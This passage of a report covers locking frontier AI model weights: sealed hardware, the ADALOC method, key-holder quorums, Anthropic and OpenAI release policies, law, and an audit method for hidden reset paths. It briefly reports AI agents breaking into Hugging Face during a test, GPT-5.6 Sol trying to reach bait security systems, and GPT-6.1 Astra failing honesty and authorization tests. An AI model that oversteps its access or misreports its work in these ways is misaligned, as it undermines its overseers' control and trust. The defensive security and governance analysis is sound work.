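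Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that the outside body issue a decryption key that only authorized chips can use, instead of a signature. The chip restriction is essential because anyone with a key without this restriction could decrypt every copy of the encrypted weights on any computer, and the body could never take the key back. A signature is safer because someone who stole the body's signing key could approve a deployment but still couldn't read the weights.

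### What must be true

| Part of the system | Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Every chip that holds readable weights has the lock | One ordinary chip can save a full copy |
| Chips | The enclosure erases its keys before an intruder reaches them | A thief with one machine may get the model |
| Chips | Nobody can replace the secure processor's software without outside approval | The developer can remove the lock |
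| Keys | No copy of the decryption keys exists outside the chips | Whoever has the copy needs no approval |
| Keys | Each approval applies to one exact file | The developer can deploy a version that nobody tested |
| Outside body | It can judge the evidence and is free to refuse | The lock causes delay and little else |
| Outside body | It can still sign when the developer needs it | A working model becomes unusable |

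The enclosure is hard to engineer. Manufacturers have protected small security chips this way for over 20 years, for example by surrounding them with a conductive mesh that sets off an alarm if cut. In a flexHEG, the alarm would erase the keys and blow fuses all over the AI chip, permanently disabling it. But AI chips give off much more heat than security chips. Petrie and colleagues calculate that cooling a 700-watt chip through 2 centimetres of solid copper would leave it 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They think liquid cooling could probably solve this. They also estimate that encrypting all the traffic between chips would take about 3% of the computing power of an NVIDIA H100.

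It is unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, or what it would cost per chip. A high cost per chip is enough to enforce some rules. If opening one enclosure cost $1 million, nobody would open 10,000 of them to build an illegal training cluster. But a thief who wants a particular model may have to open only one, and $1 million is cheap for a model that cost $100 million to train. A designer could raise the thief's cost by giving each chip the key to only its own part of the weights. Stealing a model spread over 64 chips would then take 64 successful break-ins.

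### Who can change the lock

The secure processor's software enforces the lock, so anyone who can change the software can remove it. Petrie and colleagues propose that the processor accept an update only if *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed it. But an update could also change who those parties are and how many must sign. A coalition that gathered enough signatures once could make its members the only signatories. ICANN's power to edit its own ceremony rules is a similar weakness. Requiring extra signatures for changes to the list of parties would help. Fixing the list permanently in hardware would be stronger, but then nobody could replace a member that collapsed or turned hostile.

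A safeguard against overreach creates a second reset path. Under one option in the 2024 report, chips would stop working unless they received an update about every three months, and a hostile quorum could use this to force new rules on every owner. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest letting owners return their chips to a permanent basic rule set, which might limit only how many chips can work together. Such a rule set contains no model lock, so a chip would have to erase every key that opens locked weights before switching to it. Otherwise, any owner could unlock a model by choosing the basic rules.

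### A secure module for weights

Developers could also use sealed hardware without giving an outsider any say. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank AI security needs. They placed a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth for importance, four places below confidential computing. They describe the module as specialized, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse.

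The closest existing device to a weight module is the hardware security module, which stores a cryptographic key and uses it without releasing it. Protecting an entire model this way is much harder than protecting one small key. A weight module would have to either contain the chips that run the model and handle their heat, or send the weights to outside chips that would need their own protection. It would be a model lock only if someone other than the developer controlled the approvals.

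Three of the authors work at the security company Irregular. They disclosed that the company could profit from some of the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this in mind.

### ADALOC: a lock inside the model

Researchers have also tried to make the model useless without a key. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues found this feasible against an attacker who has the weights but no authorized hardware. Their strongest locks cryptographically tie the model to unique properties of particular machines.

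*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ADALOC, a method that removes the most influential 5% of a model and uses it as the key. ADALOC ranks the neurons (calculating units) in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. It stores the weights of the top 5% in a protected place, such as an enclave, and sets them to zero in the copy that customers receive. Restoring these weights makes the model work again.

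Earlier locks of this kind tended to break when the owner fine-tuned the model. After such an update, three earlier methods let a user without the key get 76% to 87% accuracy on a test with 100 kinds of image. ADALOC avoids this by changing only the key weights during an update, so the owner only has to send out a new key. The table gives the results for one image-recognition model after it had adapted to each new task. In the last column, an attacker without the key had retrained the locked model with up to 20% of the original kind of data.

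| Task | With the key | Without the key | Random guessing | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 10% | up to 28.3% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 10% | up to 26.6% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 88.9% | 1.0% | 1% | up to 6.1% |

A language model that sorted news articles into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3% without its key, again about as good as guessing.

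Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why removing the key works. If the key covers a share *α* of each layer, locking a network of *L* layers multiplies the main part of an upper limit on the variance of its output by at most (1 − *α*)<sup>*L*</sup>. With a key covering 5% of each layer, at most 0.04% of that part remains in a 152-layer network. Up to 54% could remain in a 12-layer network, and that reduction alone would not make the model useless, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for shallower networks.

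The experiments used small classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, so we can't tell from them how well locking would protect a frontier language model. Wang and colleagues say that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but a thief would retrain the model instead. The thief would start with 95% of the weights intact and could collect plenty of text to train on. Encrypting the whole file would leave the thief no usable weights to start from.

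ADALOC's key, unlike an ordinary encryption key, is large enough for an egress limit to slow its theft. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a key containing 5% of the weights would be 100 gigabytes and take more than nine days to transfer out at 1 Mbit/s.

### Built and proposed

| Component | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Sealed enclosures for small security chips | On sale from IBM and Private Machines in 2024 |
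| Secure enclaves for AI chips | On sale, with known weaknesses against physical attacks |
| FlexHEG hardware | Demonstration under way in 2024; not yet available in September 2025 |
| ADALOC | Tested on image and text classifiers |
| Secure weight module | Proposed |
| Outside body with deployment keys | Proposed |

The flexHEG demonstration used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, and its builders did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne (2025) later compared ways to build a full version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated that model locking would take one to five years of research.

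### What a locked developer can still do

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a lock does not stop a developer from misusing its own model. Staff can run the model inside the locked cluster for as long as they like, including for the in-house research that the SL5 draft predicts will become more valuable than sales.

The lock might not stop the developer from selling hosted access, because the developer could serve customers from the cluster where it trained the model. The secure processor can't easily distinguish answers for customers from answers for testers. It could cap the output until the model was approved, but a cap of 1 gigabyte a day would still let out 250 million tokens, enough for 25,000 customers to read 10,000 tokens each. To control hosted access as well, the lock would have to restrict who receives the answers.

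Someone can also use answers that leave the cluster to help train an imitation on unlocked chips. The lock has no effect on weights trained on other hardware. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that owners would have to replace or retrofit existing chips, which gets harder as manufacturers produce more of them. Someone could also avoid the lock by intercepting new chips before they are sealed in with their secure processors. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each AI chip with its secure processor so that the AI chip cannot run alone.

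A developer might also avoid a lock that applies only above a certain amount of training. It could train several smaller networks, each below the threshold, and send each question to whichever network handled it best. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the combined system less capable. They also propose that regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

Locked hardware could be most useful after approval. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could let anyone with suitable chips download a model, while the chips blocked unapproved changes to its weights. This would add a stage between hosted access and open publication. If the approval had to be renewed, the developer or the outside body could withdraw the model later. But the model would be on thousands of strangers' machines, and a single person who extracted the readable weights could publish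 them.

### Who should hold the keys

An outside body that could veto every powerful model would be worth capturing. A government might use it to favour national companies or block a model it disliked. Petrie and colleagues answer that the hardware should be open to inspection and used only in data centres, and that the law should limit the rules it may enforce. They add that a determined government could already get similar control by letting only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and requiring them to monitor their customers. This is true, but such a system needs the cooperation of many companies, some of which would object or go to court. Changing the rules on every chip with one software update would be much easier.

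A government could also order the key holder to sign. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to authorize a release together, which secret sharing or joint signatures would make possible. Suppose three rival blocs of countries have three votes each. If a release needs five of the nine votes, no bloc can release a model alone, but any two can overrule the third. If it needs seven, any bloc can prevent a release by withholding all three of its votes.

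Rivals are less likely to collude than colleagues with the same employer, but they have more reasons to refuse to sign. A bloc with a veto could hold up a competitor's best model using safety as a pretext, or trade its signature for a concession on something else. Without a veto, it would have to trust the other two not to act together against it. Most governments would probably want a veto over other countries' models but would not want other countries to have one over theirs.

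Even an honest body can fail to act in time. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days because of a government order, and a deadlocked committee could also cut off access by failing to decide. Petrie and colleagues say that licences could reach the chips by any channel, including offline, and that existing methods can protect the signing keys. They leave recovery from a faulty update or a deleted key to further research. Approvals that never expire would keep models running if the body collapsed, but the body could never withdraw them.

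### Rival states and outsiders

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see international agreements as the most distinctive use of flexHEGs. Countries that agreed to limit AI would have to check each other's compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) covers three goals for such checks: locating AI chips, verifying that they aren't doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. Locks would help most with certification, because they can tie a test result to the exact weights that a country later deploys. They can't replace the search for chips, since a country with a secret cluster could train a model there without any lock.

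Neither side would want to give its weights to the other's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, outlines a possible solution. The countries would install simple verification hardware in their data centres. They would also build a separate data centre that could run private computations, and each country would verify it. An inspector could then test a rival's model there without being able to take it.

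A country that makes its own chips and stays out of the agreement could still deploy whatever it liked. Petrie and colleagues respond that very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so an agreement among their governments would cover most of the supply. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the 2024 report, adds an incentive to join. Exporters could sell chips more widely if the hardware guaranteed how buyers used them, so countries that accepted the conditions might get chips they otherwise couldn't buy. This offer is attractive only while the exporters' chips are clearly better than those a country can make itself.

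## Approval rules that their authors can change: company policies and law

Frontier developers approve their own releases under rules they have mostly written, and no outside body yet holds deployment keys for a frontier model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a few senior people judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and the company can rewrite the rule they apply. The law mostly requires a developer to publish a policy and follow it, and leaves much of the policy's content to the developer.

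### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

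Parts of this policy turned out to be impractical. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed and less reliable tests. The policy had also mentioned a sixfold safety margin for further scaling, but Anthropic's methods could not confidently predict this, so the company relied on rough estimates. These corrections were sensible, but they also made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic later made compliance easier again by excluding many insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security promise.

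The tests also became harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

### The February 2026 rewrite

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The reason it gave was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

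The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, meaning that it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it meets these conditions.

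*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It argues that readers were therefore wrong to think Anthropic had been "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. That is accurate about the text, but it also means the 2023 promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had no equivalent of the crew who would ignore Odysseus's orders until the ship was past the danger.

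Outside reactions were mixed. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. GovAI valued the new public reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worried that other companies would use the policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

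GovAI's worry seems justified, because every developer can point to the others as its reason for continuing, and if they all accept that reason, nobody stops. The 2026 policy allows this reasoning, which the 2023 footnote ruled out, but it requires Anthropic to explain the comparison with its competitors and to get more approvals when the comparison matters.

### Who approves a Claude release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy. Their main evidence is a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The two approvers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.

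The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies already create. Requiring more approvers for this weaker argument is a good safeguard. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the case depends heavily on it, and that decision may well fall to the two people whose power the safeguard limits.

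Outside reviewers' verdict could also come five weeks after the approval, because Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's. It must commission such a review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges highly capable, or if the trust asks for one.

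That conclusion may soon matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Doubling the pace of progress is one of the two ways to cross the threshold, though METR may have measured progress differently from how the threshold defines it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with no notice period. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect. Most of the changes it has explained look minor or helpful, and one gave the trust power over the choice of outside reviewers.

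On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. This revision is harder to judge because, although readers can compare the old and new wording, Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether any model would have needed different safeguards under the old threshold.

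Anthropic makes it hard to break its policy secretly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These measures help detect breaches of the current rules, but no one can use them to stop the company from changing the rules openly.

### GPT-6 Astra: a Critical rating and a release

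OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also keeps the decision within the company. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model rated High needs effective safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself.

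GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this rule. OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

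On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later. Because the two findings came out together, outsiders can't tell whether or when the requirement to halt applied. The announcement doesn't name anyone who approved the release. It describes the required standard in general terms, such as safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious use, and gives no pass mark.

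OpenAI did publish some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which left 8.5% rather than 41% for other safeguards to catch. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These improvements are large, but OpenAI measured them itself and wanted to release the model.

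OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through its Daybreak Blue programme. The company acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework while applying it. In August the company said that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. However, the definition of Critical that OpenAI used in September is almost word for word the one from April 2025, so the company did not loosen that threshold to get Astra past it.

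### GPT-6.1 Astra and the pauses that followed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

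These are faults in the model's behaviour, whereas the framework's High and Critical thresholds are based on capability. In its reported explanation, OpenAI did not tie the decision to a particular clause or say who made it. The decision was probably right, and it shows that a company can cancel a planned release, but it doesn't establish how badly the next model would have to do before OpenAI stopped again.

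On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's report of the launch covers the model's performance at professional work but gives no results for the behaviour that had delayed GPT-6.1. The next day OpenAI published a description of its safeguards. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI explained there that it had postponed GPT-6.1 to have more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame also cites an Axios report that some of both companies' unreleased models may never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove its risks.

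Although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had temporarily stopped the general release of new frontier models. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, to set up computing systems that better protect its weights.

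Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. The shorter wait fits the company's general position that it will do less alone than it wants everyone to do together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to the wider strategy of staying in the race to set an example, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

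The pauses support Anthropic's claim that it can act carefully without a binding rule. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, and the pressure to do so has grown. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Scripps News puts its value at about $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on the first day. OpenAI says its own September pause hurt it competitively. It now wants shared standards that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

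### What twelve companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

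The method is to find pairs of measurable thresholds. The first indicates how dangerous a model has become, and the second how well the safeguards must then work. To give an invented example, a threshold for containment (protecting the weights against theft or escape) might be that an expert team with full knowledge of the defences fails to extract the weights in three months. If a developer can't meet the second threshold, it should pause.

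The assessment covers setting and measuring thresholds under risk analysis, where the median company score was 17%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest such score among the assessment's four parts. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

In 2023 Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security to ensure that states could not steal model weights "without significant expense", but it did not specify an amount. For more dangerous models, it now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which is also imprecise. OpenAI's 2025 framework specified no security standard for Critical models.

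Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when describing important actions like pausing, and that it is often unclear who can veto a decision. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. They also predate Anthropic's February rewrite.

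### What the law requires

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published an export rule that would have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, with exceptions for some allies. The rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and developers had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, under a new president, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

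The rule had exempted published weights, so a developer would have needed permission to send its model to certain foreign data centres but not to publish the same weights online. The government still has other powers, as it showed when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Current laws mostly set requirements for developers' documents. In the European Union, duties for the most capable general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must name the attackers their security should withstand, and protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. They must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also normally need independent evaluators. When they change the framework, they must record how and why.

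California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use and explains how they secure unreleased weights, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe any use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the explanation can come after the change.

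In California, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This approach also rewards vagueness, because a company that makes fewer specific commitments can be fined for fewer violations.

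New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Amodei (2026) welcomes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as support for evaluators who work inside AI companies, but wants laws that require testing and audits. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that a government agency be able to prohibit further releases by a developer that skipped independent evaluation, or whose models an evaluation found too dangerous. The agency might have to go through a court, and any emergency order would lapse unless the court upheld it. The proposal would also require developers to describe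 how they change their safety policies, but would not restrict those changes.

### Changing a rule without emptying it

A developer that can rewrite its approval rule can bypass every safeguard the rule requires. But a rule that nobody can correct would also be dangerous. If Anthropic had been unable to change its 2023 policy, it would still be bound to a safety margin it couldn't measure and to test deadlines that it thought made the tests worse. A locked rule might also prevent a company from adding a safeguard that nobody had thought of when it wrote the rule.

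Several remedies leave room for corrections while making it harder to weaken a rule for convenience:

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Weakening a rule unnoticed | The change takes effect anyway |
| Notice period | Changing a rule to suit a model that is nearly ready | An urgent correction also has to wait |
| Outside consent | Changing a rule without independent agreement | The outsider may be slow, biased or easy to pressure |
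| Automatic expiry | Turning an emergency exception into a permanent one | The company can keep renewing it |

Publishing the reasons for a rule change is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has finished or changed. One goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, and readers can compare that claim with the original wording. Such a record makes lowering a target embarrassing, which may be enough to deter small changes but probably not when billions of dollars depend on a release.

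A notice period delays the benefit of changing a rule. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic's old weapons threshold would still have applied to Mythos 5, which came out 14 days after the revision. OpenAI's old rule would also have applied to Astra, which came out 16 days after the company confirmed that it was rewriting its framework, whatever it had changed in August. To avoid delaying useful corrections, the notice period could apply only to changes that loosen a rule. Someone who does not approve releases should judge which changes those are.

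Requiring an outsider's consent is stronger, but the protection depends on where the requirement is written. Anthropic's board must now consult the trust about changes, and could promise to obtain its agreement instead. If that promise were only in the policy, the board could remove it like any other clause, much as ICANN's committee could rewrite the rules for its own ceremonies. The requirement would have to be in a law, contract or company charter that the board cannot change alone. The outsider also needs a deadline for answering, or it could block a correction by not responding.

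Restrictions on changing approval rules should be strictest for publishing weights, because restoring a rule after release does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer could therefore fix the policy version for a model when final testing begins, and record it with the model's hash. Any later loosening would apply only to the next model. If the old rule turned out to be too strict, the release would be delayed, but the developer could end the delay by testing the model again under the new rule.

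## Comparing the cases and auditing for hidden reset paths

Each row of this table describes a step that somebody meant to work in one direction only.

| Case | One-way step | What enforces it | Who can reverse or get around it | What an outsider can check | How it failed or might fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone may download the file | Nothing; the copies spread by themselves | Nobody | That the file is public, and its hash | The developer learns of a danger after the upload |
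| Claude Mythos Preview | Only admitted organisations get answers | Accounts and keys | Anthropic and some of its vendors' staff | Almost nothing | Contractors got in through a vendor's environment |
| Anthropic's weight controls | Weights stay on controlled servers | A second approver; egress limits | Two colluding insiders; anyone covered by an exception | General certificates and redacted reports | Someone uses an unpublished exception |
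| SL5 draft standard | Weights can leave an enclave only very slowly | Hardware speed limit; custodians | A custodian and a second authorized person, with a drive | Which software a chip is running | Bribed couriers; managers who reclassify the model |
| Confidential inference | The key goes only to approved software | Attestation and a key service | Whoever edits the approved list | Very little, unless the developer keeps a public log | Stolen attestation keys; old software still on the list |
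| Root key ceremony | Nobody uses the key without three officers | Safes, smartcards and outside officers | ICANN staff, under emergency rules | The broadcast and the signatures | In 2020 a committee let staff stand in for the officers |
| Apple's key vaults | Nobody can change the firmware again | Destroyed administrative cards | Nobody, if every card is gone | Very little | A card survives; new records go to a weaker vault |
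| Model locking | A model stays on its cluster until an outside body approves it | Sealed chips | The outside body; whoever can update the chips | Nothing yet, since nobody has built it | An update changes who must approve |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | No further scaling without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | The old and new wording | Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026 |

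Of the steps compared here, only publishing weights and destroying Apple's cards stay final without further work. The others last only as long as a person or company keeps enforcing them, and the enforcer can often stop. Model locking would move that decision to an outsider, who could also change their mind.

Outsiders can check the most when a step leaves public evidence. Anyone can verify a signature made with the root key or compare two published versions of a policy. The evidence for access controls is in private logs, so the public mostly has to rely on what the company says about them.

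Researchers have broken secure enclaves in the laboratory. In the other cases where a step failed, people bypassed the main control or rewrote it. An auditor who had tested only Anthropic's customer accounts or only the three-officer rule would probably have missed the problem.

### Starting from the forbidden outcome

An auditor looking for reset paths can start with the result that nobody should be able to bring about, and then look for anyone who could:

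1. Write down the forbidden outcome, for example that someone has a readable copy of the model outside the enclave.
2. List every copy of the weights, every key that decrypts them, and every administrator.
3. Draw every move that changes who has access to what, including recovery, maintenance and emergency procedures.
4. Search the drawing for any route to the forbidden outcome.
5. Find the smallest group of people who could take such a route.
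6. Test the controls with a drill.
7. Repeat the search after each change to the system.

The definition of the forbidden outcome should include earlier checkpoints, compressed versions and fine-tuned copies. If it covers only the final file, identified by its hash, an almost identical checkpoint from the day before doesn't count, and the auditor may never look for it. The auditor should also check that the model isn't already public. If it is, RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies.

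The list in step 2 takes the most work. Weights may be in backups and old experiments as well as on the main servers. The list should also include programs that can read files or change permissions. RAND's 2026 report warns that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show employees material from projects they aren't allowed to see. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and access keys from other people's private repositories.

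A computer can do most of steps 4 and 5. For each group of people, it lists everything they can reach with their own permissions, adds whatever those things let them reach, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the forbidden outcome is on the final list, the group is large enough to cause it. The computer checks every person alone, then every pair, then every group of three. For 500 people with relevant permissions, that is 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three, which is manageable.

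The effective quorum is the size of the smallest successful group. It may be well below the number in the official rule, partly because the search counts people while the rule often counts approvals. One person with two accounts may be able to give both approvals.

A drill should use a dummy file, because a successful drill on the real weights could itself release the model. The auditor could ask the night staff to restore the dummy urgently while the usual approvers are unavailable, and see what they do. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team that can read the system's design and code and tests what an insider could do. If the testers obtain the dummy file, the route exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out because another team might get through.

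Some irregularities appear only when the person who normally runs a system is away. RAND therefore includes mandatory holidays and rotating duties in its second-highest level of protection for research. A drill during one of these absences would also test whether a colleague can do the job without borrowing the absent person's password.

The final step is to decide how often to repeat the audit, which depends on how quickly things change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring software settings continuously. Once the diagram is in a computer, the search for the smallest group can run whenever anyone's permissions change.

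### An example with five key holders

Suppose a developer has retired a model and encrypted its weights. A key service will decrypt them only if three of five key holders approve, each using their own signing key. The developer tells the public that a release needs approval from three people.

The key service also has an administrator, who replaces holders when they resign or lose their keys. She can replace three of them with accounts she controls, approve the release three times, and get the weights, so the effective quorum is one. Splitting the decryption key itself would have prevented this particular attack.

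The developer repairs the approver list so that replacing a holder requires approval from three current holders. The service also notifies all five and waits a week before making the change. This makes a lockout more likely, because if three holders lose their keys, nobody can replace them. The developer may want a recovery procedure for that case, but the auditor would have to add it to the drawing.

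The auditor runs the search again and finds that the effective quorum is still one, because any one of four storage administrators can copy an unencrypted checkpoint from a backup server without using the key service. The checkpoint is from two weeks before the end of training and is almost as capable as the finished model.

Encrypting the checkpoint in place and then destroying the key would not reliably erase it. A July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* advises against this method for any device that held sensitive data before encryption was turned on. Overwriting the file can also miss data. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900, so old data may survive in the other 124. The developer should either destroy the drive or, if it trusts the manufacturer's implementation, use the drive's own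 erase command.

Once the checkpoint is gone, the effective quorum rises to two, because any two of six engineers can sign new software for the key service, including a version that skips the approvals. The developer then achieves the three-person rule it advertised by also requiring three holders to approve new software.

The table shows the chance that enough people are corrupt to take at least one route, if each person independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt and nobody has two of these jobs.

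| Stage of the repair | Effective quorum | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 1 | 25% |
| Approver list repaired | 1 | 21% |
| Old checkpoint destroyed | 2 | 3.4% |
| Software changes protected | 3 | 0.12% |

The first repair barely lowers the risk, because it removes one of five people who could each take the weights alone. An auditor should report how many groups could succeed, as well as the size of the smallest such group. With six engineers, 15 different pairs could sign the altered software.

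### Kinds of reset path

The cases and the example contain seven kinds of reset path. An auditor can look for all of them in step 3, when drawing the possible moves.

| Kind | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | An old checkpoint on a backup server | Search all storage for files large enough to hold the weights, and compare them with the inventory |
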